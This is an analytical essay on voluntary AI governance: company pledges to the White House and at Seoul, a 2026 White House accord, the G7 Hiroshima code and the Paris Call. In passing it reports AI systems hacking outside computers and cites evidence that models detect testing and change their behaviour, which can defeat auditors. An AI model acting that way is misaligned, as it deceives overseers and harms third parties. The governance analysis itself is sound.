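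The drafters could also draw on settled law. States had just restated their duties in the Montreux Document, and rules on self-defence and the treatment of prisoners already existed. In a newer field, experts may still disagree about what makes a product safe, so an auditor would have no accepted standard to apply.

A complaint process is easier to use when the harm is visible. Someone beaten by a guard knows it happened and can often identify the company. People exposed to a small risk of a large accident may not know a company has broken its promise until the accident happens.

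The security industry also has many companies, and clients can replace most of them. If the association expels one, 188 others remain under the code. In an industry with only three or four leading companies, expelling one could leave a large share of the dangerous activity outside the code, and the company would know this when it negotiated.

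## Company pledges collected by governments: Washington and Seoul

A government that wants AI companies to be more careful, but has no law to make them, can ask them for promises. A collected pledge is a set of promises that a government solicits from companies and announces, in which only the companies commit to anything. AI developers have made three prominent ones: to the White House in July 2023, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again on 29 September 2026.

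Government involvement makes these pledges harder to classify than a policy on a company's website. All three arguably count as soft law if a state's endorsement is enough, and President Trump signed the latest one. But the governments promised nothing themselves and set no standard for companies that stayed out, so each promise is still a corporate declaration that the company can withdraw on its own. The private security companies were in a similar position when they signed their code in 2010, before anyone could check whether they followed it.

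### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities, with both staff and outsiders trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
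- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do and how safe they are;
- do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

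The Biden administration presented the companies' commitments as a first step. Its announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also promised an executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the commitments stayed in place.

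The July 2023 version of the White House pledges applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the signing company's best existing model. Read literally, neither version covered the chatbots people were already using.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether companies had kept their voluntary commitments. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers turned each of 30 excerpts from the text into a yes-or-no question. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To pass the first, a company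 had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority.

They accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. The two agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3.

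The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results. The lower figure fits the company scores better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three questions, and the other two companies that scored seem to have passed one each, which makes 8 passes out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent. The companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4 per cent.

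A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. They also have good reason to say little about how they guard their weights, since the details could help a thief. Still, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats without describing how it worked, and on each of the three questions about weights, at least one company passed, so the others could probably have said more.

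In other respects the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, although only eight of the 16 make models that produce them. A company that makes only text models could earn four of its 30 points for a promise that did not apply to its models. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

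The study also cannot show that the pledge changed the companies' behaviour, because it has no comparison with what they would have done without it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they also had a commercial reason to advertise those capabilities. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69.0 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

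The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises, but only weak evidence of how many they broke. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories directly about their progress. Six answered, and the magazine similarly found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment, fit the promises to each kind of company, and require signatories to report what they have done, for instance after six months.

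### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most capable models and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It would explain how it planned to stay below these thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies promised to publish frameworks covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also reaffirmed most of the 2023 White House commitments.

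Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Its tests show that a new model can do this, so it adds filters and tighter security, then tests again. If the model still gives too much help, the company must not release it. This promise would be demanding if someone else applied it, but the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The text recommends taking advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including the company's home government, but only "as appropriate".

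Nine of the sixteen companies that signed at first were American. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. By February 2025, the British government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also listed Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to 20.

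Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and announced the commitments together, and the British government published them on its website. The document names no drafter, so it is harder to establish who wrote it. Its central idea predated the summit, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies with thresholds, and Britain had described similar practices in a paper before the first AI summit in 2023.

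### Twelve frameworks out of twenty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, all of them Seoul signatories. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August.

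By METR's count, the eight signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies. This count will be less informative about the Seoul pledge's effect from now on, because California's law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026. An American signatory that publishes a new one may be doing so only because of that law.

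It is harder to count how often companies have weakened their frameworks, because one revision can loosen some requirements and tighten others. There are at least three clear cases, from two companies. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. The following month Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against, shortly before releasing a model that had to meet that standard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

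The last change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not control. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text allows a company's approach to evolve with the science as long as the company explains the change publicly, which Anthropic did. The signatories never appointed anyone to decide whether that allowance covers giving up a commitment to stop.

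### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House and signed a one-page pledge with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

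Governments normally solicit the pledges they collect, but this one apparently began with a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended, but their companies did not sign.

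News reports used two titles for the result. Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly the same document, since accounts under both titles describe a four-point text that the same six companies signed on the same day, and both quote the phrase "robust internal controls".

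*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes the accord as calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". Each company is to have internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they hack other systems. Its staff and an independent external auditor each check whether the controls work, and a board committee evaluates both reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

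Only the companies made promises in the accord, so it has no binding force in international law, even with a president's signature. Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By that date they are also to announce how they will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they must have "minimum internal standards" for these controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

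The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none. But a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also appears to set its own standards, so six companies could have six different minimums.

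### The six questions

| Test question | Seoul, 2024 | Washington, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could those affected influence the draft? | Companies and governments could. There was no public consultation on a draft | Executives and officials could. Nobody consulted the public in the week it took to write |
| 2. Can others join on equal terms? | Mostly. Four more companies accepted the same text, though it sets out no procedure for joining | Unclear. Zuckerberg described it as open to the whole industry, but the announced terms do not explain how to join |
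| 3. Is there one public, authoritative text and list of adherents? | Yes. The British government keeps both on its website | Partly. Trump posted the text on social media, and it goes by two names |
| 4. Must adherents publish comparable reports? | No. Companies promised public information on how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets, but no common format | No. The auditors' reports go to each company's board |
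| 5. Does an outsider check conduct and hear complaints? | No. Companies need only explain how outsiders take part in their assessments, "if at all" | Partly. An external auditor checks the controls, but the company hires it, and no complaints procedure exists |
| 6. Is there a fixed procedure for revision and withdrawal? | No. Companies must explain changes in their approach, but the text does not say how to amend it or leave | No. The accord only mentions possible future laws |

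The Washington accord provides stronger outside checks than the Seoul pledges, though how much stronger depends on terms the companies have not announced. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but under the terms announced so far, a company could choose the auditor without outside approval, and its board could keep an unfavourable report private.

The government could fill some of this gap. Trump suggested in September that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and the task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The companies do not control the task force, so it could serve as an outside reviewer. But the accord contains no penalties, and the White House has not announced that the task force may see the audits.

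Seoul has a more basic advantage in its stable text and list. The Washington document circulates on social media under two names, with its deadlines in a separate post on another platform, which makes it harder to hold a company to it. A web page like the one the White House had for the 2023 commitments would solve most of this.

### The case for collected pledges

One argument for these pledges is that governments can collect them faster than a legislature can pass a law. The 2026 accord went from a dinner conversation to signature in about a week, and the 2023 commitments came less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues criticize the results but acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across countries with different laws. Londono calls the 2026 accord "in many ways a positive step".

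It is easier to agree quickly on a text that contains few new commitments. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The 2023 commitments already included outside testing. Speed would be a better argument for these pledges if the first had produced results that outsiders could confirm and the second had built on those results.

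The Seoul pledge's reach is more impressive. Chinese, Emirati, Korean, European and American companies accepted the same text, which their governments could hardly have negotiated as a treaty in a few months. Yet of the five Chinese and Emirati signatories, only G42 had published a framework by METR's count. The others may have done useful work privately, but their signatures alone don't show it. The Washington accord was not an attempt at international reach, since all six signatories are American.

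The best argument for these pledges is that they create a standard against which companies can be judged. Wang and colleagues needed the 2023 text to do their scoring, and the Seoul commitments made it possible to say that eight companies had failed to publish a framework they had promised. Such standards can also become law. California requires frameworks much like those promised at Seoul. Several companies had frameworks before the summit, so it was not solely responsible for the practice, but it helped make such frameworks expected in the industry.

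This argument works much better for precise promises that anyone can check, such as publishing a document, than for vague ones, such as advancing privacy.

### The case against them

Critics object that the companies choose whether to sign, help to write the promises and then judge their own performance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes this criticism most systematically, comparing six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act, American regulation of medical devices and the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria. Rost considers an arrangement legitimate if its decisions are publicly justified in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept. The paper rates the voluntary commitments "failing", which means that they do not meet the core requirements and have no working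 mechanism for doing so. It rates medical-device regulation "adequate" because companies must submit evidence that any qualified person can review.

Rost acknowledges that these ratings are one person's judgment, using a framework that the same person developed, and that another analyst might disagree about borderline cases. A sceptic could also say that including voluntary commitments biases the comparison, since they have the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost replies that these commitments are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems, and tests the overall pattern with and without them.

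When a government relies on a company's promise instead of legislating, the company has a much weaker case for saying that the promise restricts only itself and needs no justification.

This is close to what has happened in Washington. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Hours before the lunch, Trump had promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. The accord also followed a series of incidents in which AI systems hacked outside computers. Robin Jia, a computer scientist interviewed by Rugaber and colleagues, cited these incidents as a reason not to put "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

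Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Even a good auditor who sees only test results may therefore certify a model that behaves differently in use, and publishing the results would not reveal the difference. This is a reason to give auditors wider access, including to records of how models behave after release, and to doubt that an audit of a model could ever be as conclusive as an audit of a company's accounts.

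Zuckerberg and Amodei have both called the accord "a start". Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Calling a weak text a start is a reasonable defence if someone has the motive and the power to strengthen it. The private security companies had clients who would not hire them without outside supervision. The American government also buys AI, and could require its suppliers to publish their audits and accept a complaints procedure without waiting for Congress. So far the White House has asked the six companies only to keep their own promises on time.

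## Government codes and joint declarations: the Hiroshima Process and the Paris Call

Governments can write a code themselves and ask companies to follow it, as the G7 did for AI developers in October 2023. They can also sign a declaration together with companies, as several did at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The G7's code is soft law on almost any definition, because governments adopted it to guide conduct. The Paris text is harder to classify because both governments and companies made promises in it.

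### Eleven actions for AI developers

The G7 started the Hiroshima Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October its leaders issued a short set of principles and a longer Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code asks them to:

1. find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
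2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release;
3. report publicly what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about risks and incidents with each other, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, where technically feasible;
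8. prioritise research on reducing risks;
9. prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the material they train on.

For the first action, the code recommends both internal and independent external testing, and lists dangers to test for, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The code also states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose unacceptable risks to safety or human rights, but it does not define an unacceptable risk or set a threshold at which a developer must stop.

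Much of the code came from a pledge that companies made to the White House in July 2023. All eight commitments in the pledge reappear in the code, including the idea of rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only actions 5, 10 and 11 of the code have no close counterpart in the pledge. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the American government helped write both texts and had said that it wanted the pledge to support Japan's work in the G7.

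The legal character of the promises changed between July, when seven companies described what they themselves would do, and October, when governments told every developer of advanced AI what it should do, whether or not it had agreed. Companies cannot amend the governments' code, though they can still ignore it without breaking any law.

The G7 did not consult widely on the draft. The European Commission, which takes part in G7 meetings, ran an online survey on the eleven draft principles for about a week in October 2023. Small organisations would have struggled to hear about the survey and reply in that time, unlike companies with policy departments. Developing countries had no vote on the text. In May 2024, Japan launched a "Friends Group" with 49 countries and regions. Its members support the process, but the G7 still controls the code.

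### What developers tell the OECD

When the G7 leaders issued the code, they promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed it. The OECD designed a questionnaire, tested it with 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, and opened it to all developers in February 2025.

The questionnaire has seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and secures its systems;
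- what it publishes about its systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it marks AI-generated content;
- what safety research it does or funds;
- how its work benefits society.

The answers appear on a public website. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify what the organisations write.

Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD published its first analysis in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, a large group of Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and SoftBank, several small firms and a South Korean school. Meta and the Chinese developers had not reported. The number of reports is a poor measure of how much of the industry follows the code, because one report from a leading developer covers far more of the risk than ten from companies that mostly build products on models made by others.

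The OECD found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society. Many organisations combined adversarial testing with automated tools. Methods for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside a few large companies. These findings are useful for showing what developers consider good practice, but they are much weaker evidence of what developers do, because the OECD relied only on developers' own accounts and organisations with little to show could choose not to take part.

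The reports are also difficult to compare, because each organisation defines and classifies risks in its own way and most answers are free text.

Still, the Hiroshima Process's standard questions are an improvement on what came before. MLex reported from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that speakers, including the Canadian developer Cohere, found companies' responses to the various voluntary commitments patchy and the overlapping requests for information confusing. Experts at the summit thought that a clear picture of the risks might require legislation. The questionnaire makes it easier to notice when a company has avoided a subject, and a legislature could use it as a starting point for compulsory reporting.

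### Who promised what in Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes an invitation to practitioners, researchers and people from industry. About 50 people joined the discussions by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

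The declaration that came out of the meeting makes some promises on behalf of everyone and others only for "policy makers" or developers. The complete text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) divides up as follows:

| | Firmer commitments | Weaker or qualified wording |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | The repository "could" include test protocols and results. Signatories "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
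| Policy makers | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern | "Recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclose what their models can do, their limitations and known risks. Install ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Are committed to "working on" a governance structure with independent oversight. "Acknowledge the risk" that people strip the safeguards from open models |

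The promise on shutdown is the most concrete, because an outsider could ask a developer whether it can stop a model during training and how it has tested this. It also covers internal use, where a company may run its most capable models before the public knows they exist.

The promise on independent evaluation is weak. A developer has to support such evaluation only where appropriate, and the text adds that this should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives outside testers a week with each model could keep its promise without changing that. It could also decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular release, since the declaration does not name anyone else to make that decision.

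The text calls for "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", official oversight and independent evaluation. This wording is much stricter, but a developer has no standards to comply with unless a national authority has set or recognised them. The text also doesn't specify which country's authority counts. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

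The text commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" to the common framework and to sharing information, but the Dutch list of signatories contains only governments and companies, so some of the people it commits may not have made those promises.

### Different versions of one declaration

The host published the English text that evening as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared the same day, and the Dutch ministry posted its version the next morning. The texts have three different titles, and the Canadian and Dutch versions also differ in more important ways:

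| | Canada, 9 November | Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |
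| Areas needing urgent results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same, plus verification |
| New signatories | Open to new endorsements, with updates under way | No information |

Late signatures could explain why the Dutch list has three more governments than the Canadian one, since Canada last changed its page about ten hours before the Dutch version went up. But the Dutch page says all nine governments signed on 9 November. Late signatures also cannot explain why a company and four civil society groups are missing from the Dutch list.

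Japan is the most puzzling case. The Dutch list includes the Japanese government but not Sakana AI, a Japanese company, while the Canadian list includes Sakana AI but not the government. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had taken part in the meeting but had not signed the final document. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Andy Burnham joined the call, but this does not establish that Britain signed, because Bessent also joined and his government did not sign.

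The word "verification" appears in both the French and Dutch versions. It has little legal weight because it is in an introductory list of subjects on which the participants agreed, not in a commitment, but it may matter more politically. In arms control, verification means that outsiders confirm what a government or company reports, which goes beyond better reporting. If someone later proposed inspections under the Call, one signatory could cite a version in which everyone agreed that verification was urgent, while another could cite a version that does not mention it.

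Two governments that signed the same declaration published different lists of signatories, and readers had no rule for deciding between them because nobody was responsible for keeping the text. This does not show that anyone tried to mislead, since officials may have copied an earlier draft or received the list at different times. A treaty's depositary would have prevented the discrepancy. France could prevent it more simply by naming its own page as the authoritative version and recording each change to the list there, with the date and a confirmation from the new signatory.

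### The six questions

| Test question | Hiroshima code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could those affected influence the draft? | Partly. G7 governments wrote it, with a short European survey on the principles | Partly. Macron invited governments, companies and researchers, but the public had no known chance to comment |
| 2. Can others join on equal terms? | Partly. Any developer can follow the code and report, but countries outside the G7 have no vote on revisions | Mostly. Canada describes it as open to new endorsements, but the text has no procedure for joining |
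| 3. Is there one public, authoritative text and list of adherents? | Mostly. There is one text and a public list of organisations that report, though nobody formally signs the code | No. Official versions differ in both wording and signatories |
| 4. Must adherents publish comparable reports? | Partly. Reports answer common questions, but they are voluntary and mostly free text | Not yet. Signatories promised to publish findings in a standard format, without a template or deadline |
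| 5. Does an outsider check conduct and hear complaints? | No. The OECD publishes the reports without verifying them | Partly, on paper. Independent evaluation is qualified, and the promised whistleblower channels are not a complaints procedure for the public |
| 6. Is there a fixed procedure for revision and withdrawal? | No. The G7 promised to review the code as necessary but set no date | No |

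The Hiroshima code has a working reporting system, while the Paris Call so far has only a promise of one. The code's weakness is that a small group of rich countries set the rules and most of the companies never committed to following them. In Paris the companies did make their own commitments, some of which go further than the code. But a developer that took part in both could satisfy nearly everything by filling in the questionnaire, without changing its practices.

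The Call's text appeared within hours of the meeting, so its drafters must have prepared most of it beforehand. It is too early to judge the Call by its results because the common framework and repository are still to come. A template for publishing test results would be a good first step because it would let outsiders check one of the vaguer promises.

### "Lacks teeth"

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Call soon after its release. According to Stanciuc's summary, the group thinks the Call "lacks teeth", and the article itself notes that the signatories agreed on no common limits for risk. One developer can therefore consider a model too dangerous to release while another releases a similar one, and both comply with the Call.

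In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA had already argued for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The agency would establish common "red lines" for AI and check that developers respect them. CeSIA expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It accepts that nuclear plants and data centres are quite different, but thinks some of the methods for checking nuclear plants would also work for data centres.

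During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, CeSIA had also joined two other groups in calling for limits on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The Paris Call mentions loss of control as a risk but contains no such limit. Canada's list of signatories nevertheless includes AI Safety Connect. An organisation can consistently call for such limits and sign the Call if it sees the Call as a basis for stricter rules and not as a replacement for them.

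A defender of the Call could answer that most of its signatories would not have signed if it had set common limits. Several competing companies publicly agreed to be able to shut down their models, and they might not have accepted a threshold that others set. The Call also allows for binding rules, because it requires compliance with whatever standards national authorities adopt.

This is a fair defence of signing the Call, but it doesn't answer CeSIA's objection. A text without common limits leaves each developer to decide how much risk other people should bear, even if more parties support it. The support was also not very wide, since Google, Meta, China and the United States all stayed out. The defence would be more convincing if the signatories had set a date for returning to the question of common limits.

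### Does citation turn a pledge into soft law?

The Paris Call refers to several earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments, that have "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain, had already issued a statement at the Paris AI summit noting the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits.

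The Hiroshima code does not need this support, since governments wrote it. The Seoul commitments are a company pledge, so the references raise the question of whether a pledge becomes soft law once enough governments have cited it. The argument that it does runs like this:

1. A text is soft law if states adopt or endorse it in order to guide conduct.
2. States endorse a text when they repeatedly cite it with approval.
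3. Governments cite the Seoul commitments because they want developers to behave accordingly.
4. Therefore, the Seoul commitments have become soft law.

Repetition matters elsewhere in international law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ accepted that a series of General Assembly resolutions can show the gradual emergence of a belief that something is law. In domestic law, a court deciding whether a developer was careless could look at what the industry has promised, and might give more weight to a promise that dozens of governments have described as important. This would resemble how the Dutch courts used the UN Guiding Principles against Shell.

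The second step is the weakest, because governments cite texts for many reasons. The General Assembly has formally stated that when it "notes" or "takes note of" a document, it neither approves nor disapproves. The countries that mentioned the voluntary commitments in February 2025 also only "noted" them. By contrast, the Human Rights Council "endorsed" the Guiding Principles in a decision about that text alone.

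The Paris Call's wording is warmer, but the sentence credits past work without recommending that anyone follow it. The list also includes a G7 meeting and a session of the UN Security Council, and neither can become a rule of conduct, however often governments refer to it.

The list also includes a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", probably the appeal described in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In that appeal, leaders from more than twenty countries asked on 21 September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign it. If the two are the same text, France hosted and signed a declaration seven weeks later that cites the appeal as groundwork. In that case, a government's citation of a document is poor evidence that it accepts the document's requirements.

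The ICJ's reasoning also supports company pledges less than it appears to. In the nuclear case, states had adopted resolutions about what states themselves may do, yet the judges did not find that these had created a ban, partly because many governments had voted against them or abstained. The Seoul commitments came from companies, and governments have accepted no obligations of their own by citing them. Repeated citations of a pledge may also add no scrutiny if each drafter copied the reference from an earlier declaration.

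Companies keep control of a pledge however many governments cite it. About 60 governments had noted the Seoul commitments by February 2025. A year later Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its safety policy without needing permission from any of them. The governments also could not amend the Seoul text or apply it to a developer that had never signed.

The UN Global Compact likewise remains a private instrument in Kalimo and Staal's classification, despite years of support from the General Assembly.

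A pledge therefore becomes soft law when governments or an international body take over its content, recommend it to developers in general, and decide for themselves when to change it, not merely when they cite it. The G7 did this with the White House commitments in October 2023 and hardly needed to cite them. Under the broader definition that Shelton accepts, the Seoul text may already count as private soft law, but governments would have no more control over it as a result.

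### New Delhi, the UN and Manchester

Later texts and forums offer a chance to see whether governments are moving in this direction. They differ a good deal in who can take part:

| | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. Companies made separate commitments | A non-binding declaration and a collected pledge |
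| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from 2026 | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society joining the discussion | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Britain wants to negotiate it through the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Proposed international principles |

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In it, governments speak favourably of voluntary measures by industry but do not recommend the thresholds of the Seoul commitments. The companies made promises on other subjects in New Delhi, agreeing to share anonymised statistics about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings.

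The summit therefore kept the two kinds of text separate, so it is easy to tell who promised what. This separation also shows how little the Seoul pledge had advanced in almost two years. If repeated references were gradually turning the pledge into a standard, a declaration with this many supporters would have been an obvious place to adopt it. CeSIA's title, "seven chakras and zero constraint for AI" in translation, refers to the summit's seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras.

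The UN dialogue has the widest participation. The General Assembly created it and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. People from outside government have a substantial role in it. Finlay, who co-led its discussion on safety, heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay argues that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists.

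But like the Internet Governance Forum, the dialogue does not negotiate rules. If its summary mentions the Seoul commitments, that will show that participants discussed them, and perhaps that many approved of them. States would still have to adopt a text, for instance in the General Assembly, where companies can lobby but cannot vote.

Britain's plan could go further. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the British government wanted to take international norms for AI to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November Burnham named the proposal and set out its four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, so people in Britain have a direct interest in how demanding the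 compact is.

The G20's one great advantage over the Paris meeting is that its members include both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Its weakness is that most countries are not members, and African governments other than South Africa's would be represented only through the African Union. Britain could reduce this problem by publishing a draft for comment and letting any country join afterwards and vote on revisions.

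The compact will also need clear wording about companies. If it only welcomes the Seoul commitments, the companies will still be free to rewrite them. G20 governments could instead recommend in their own name that every frontier developer set thresholds, publish the results of specified tests and accept an outside check. That text would be soft law even if no company signed it. If companies sign, Britain should list their promises separately from those of governments, so readers can see who has agreed to what and who can change it.
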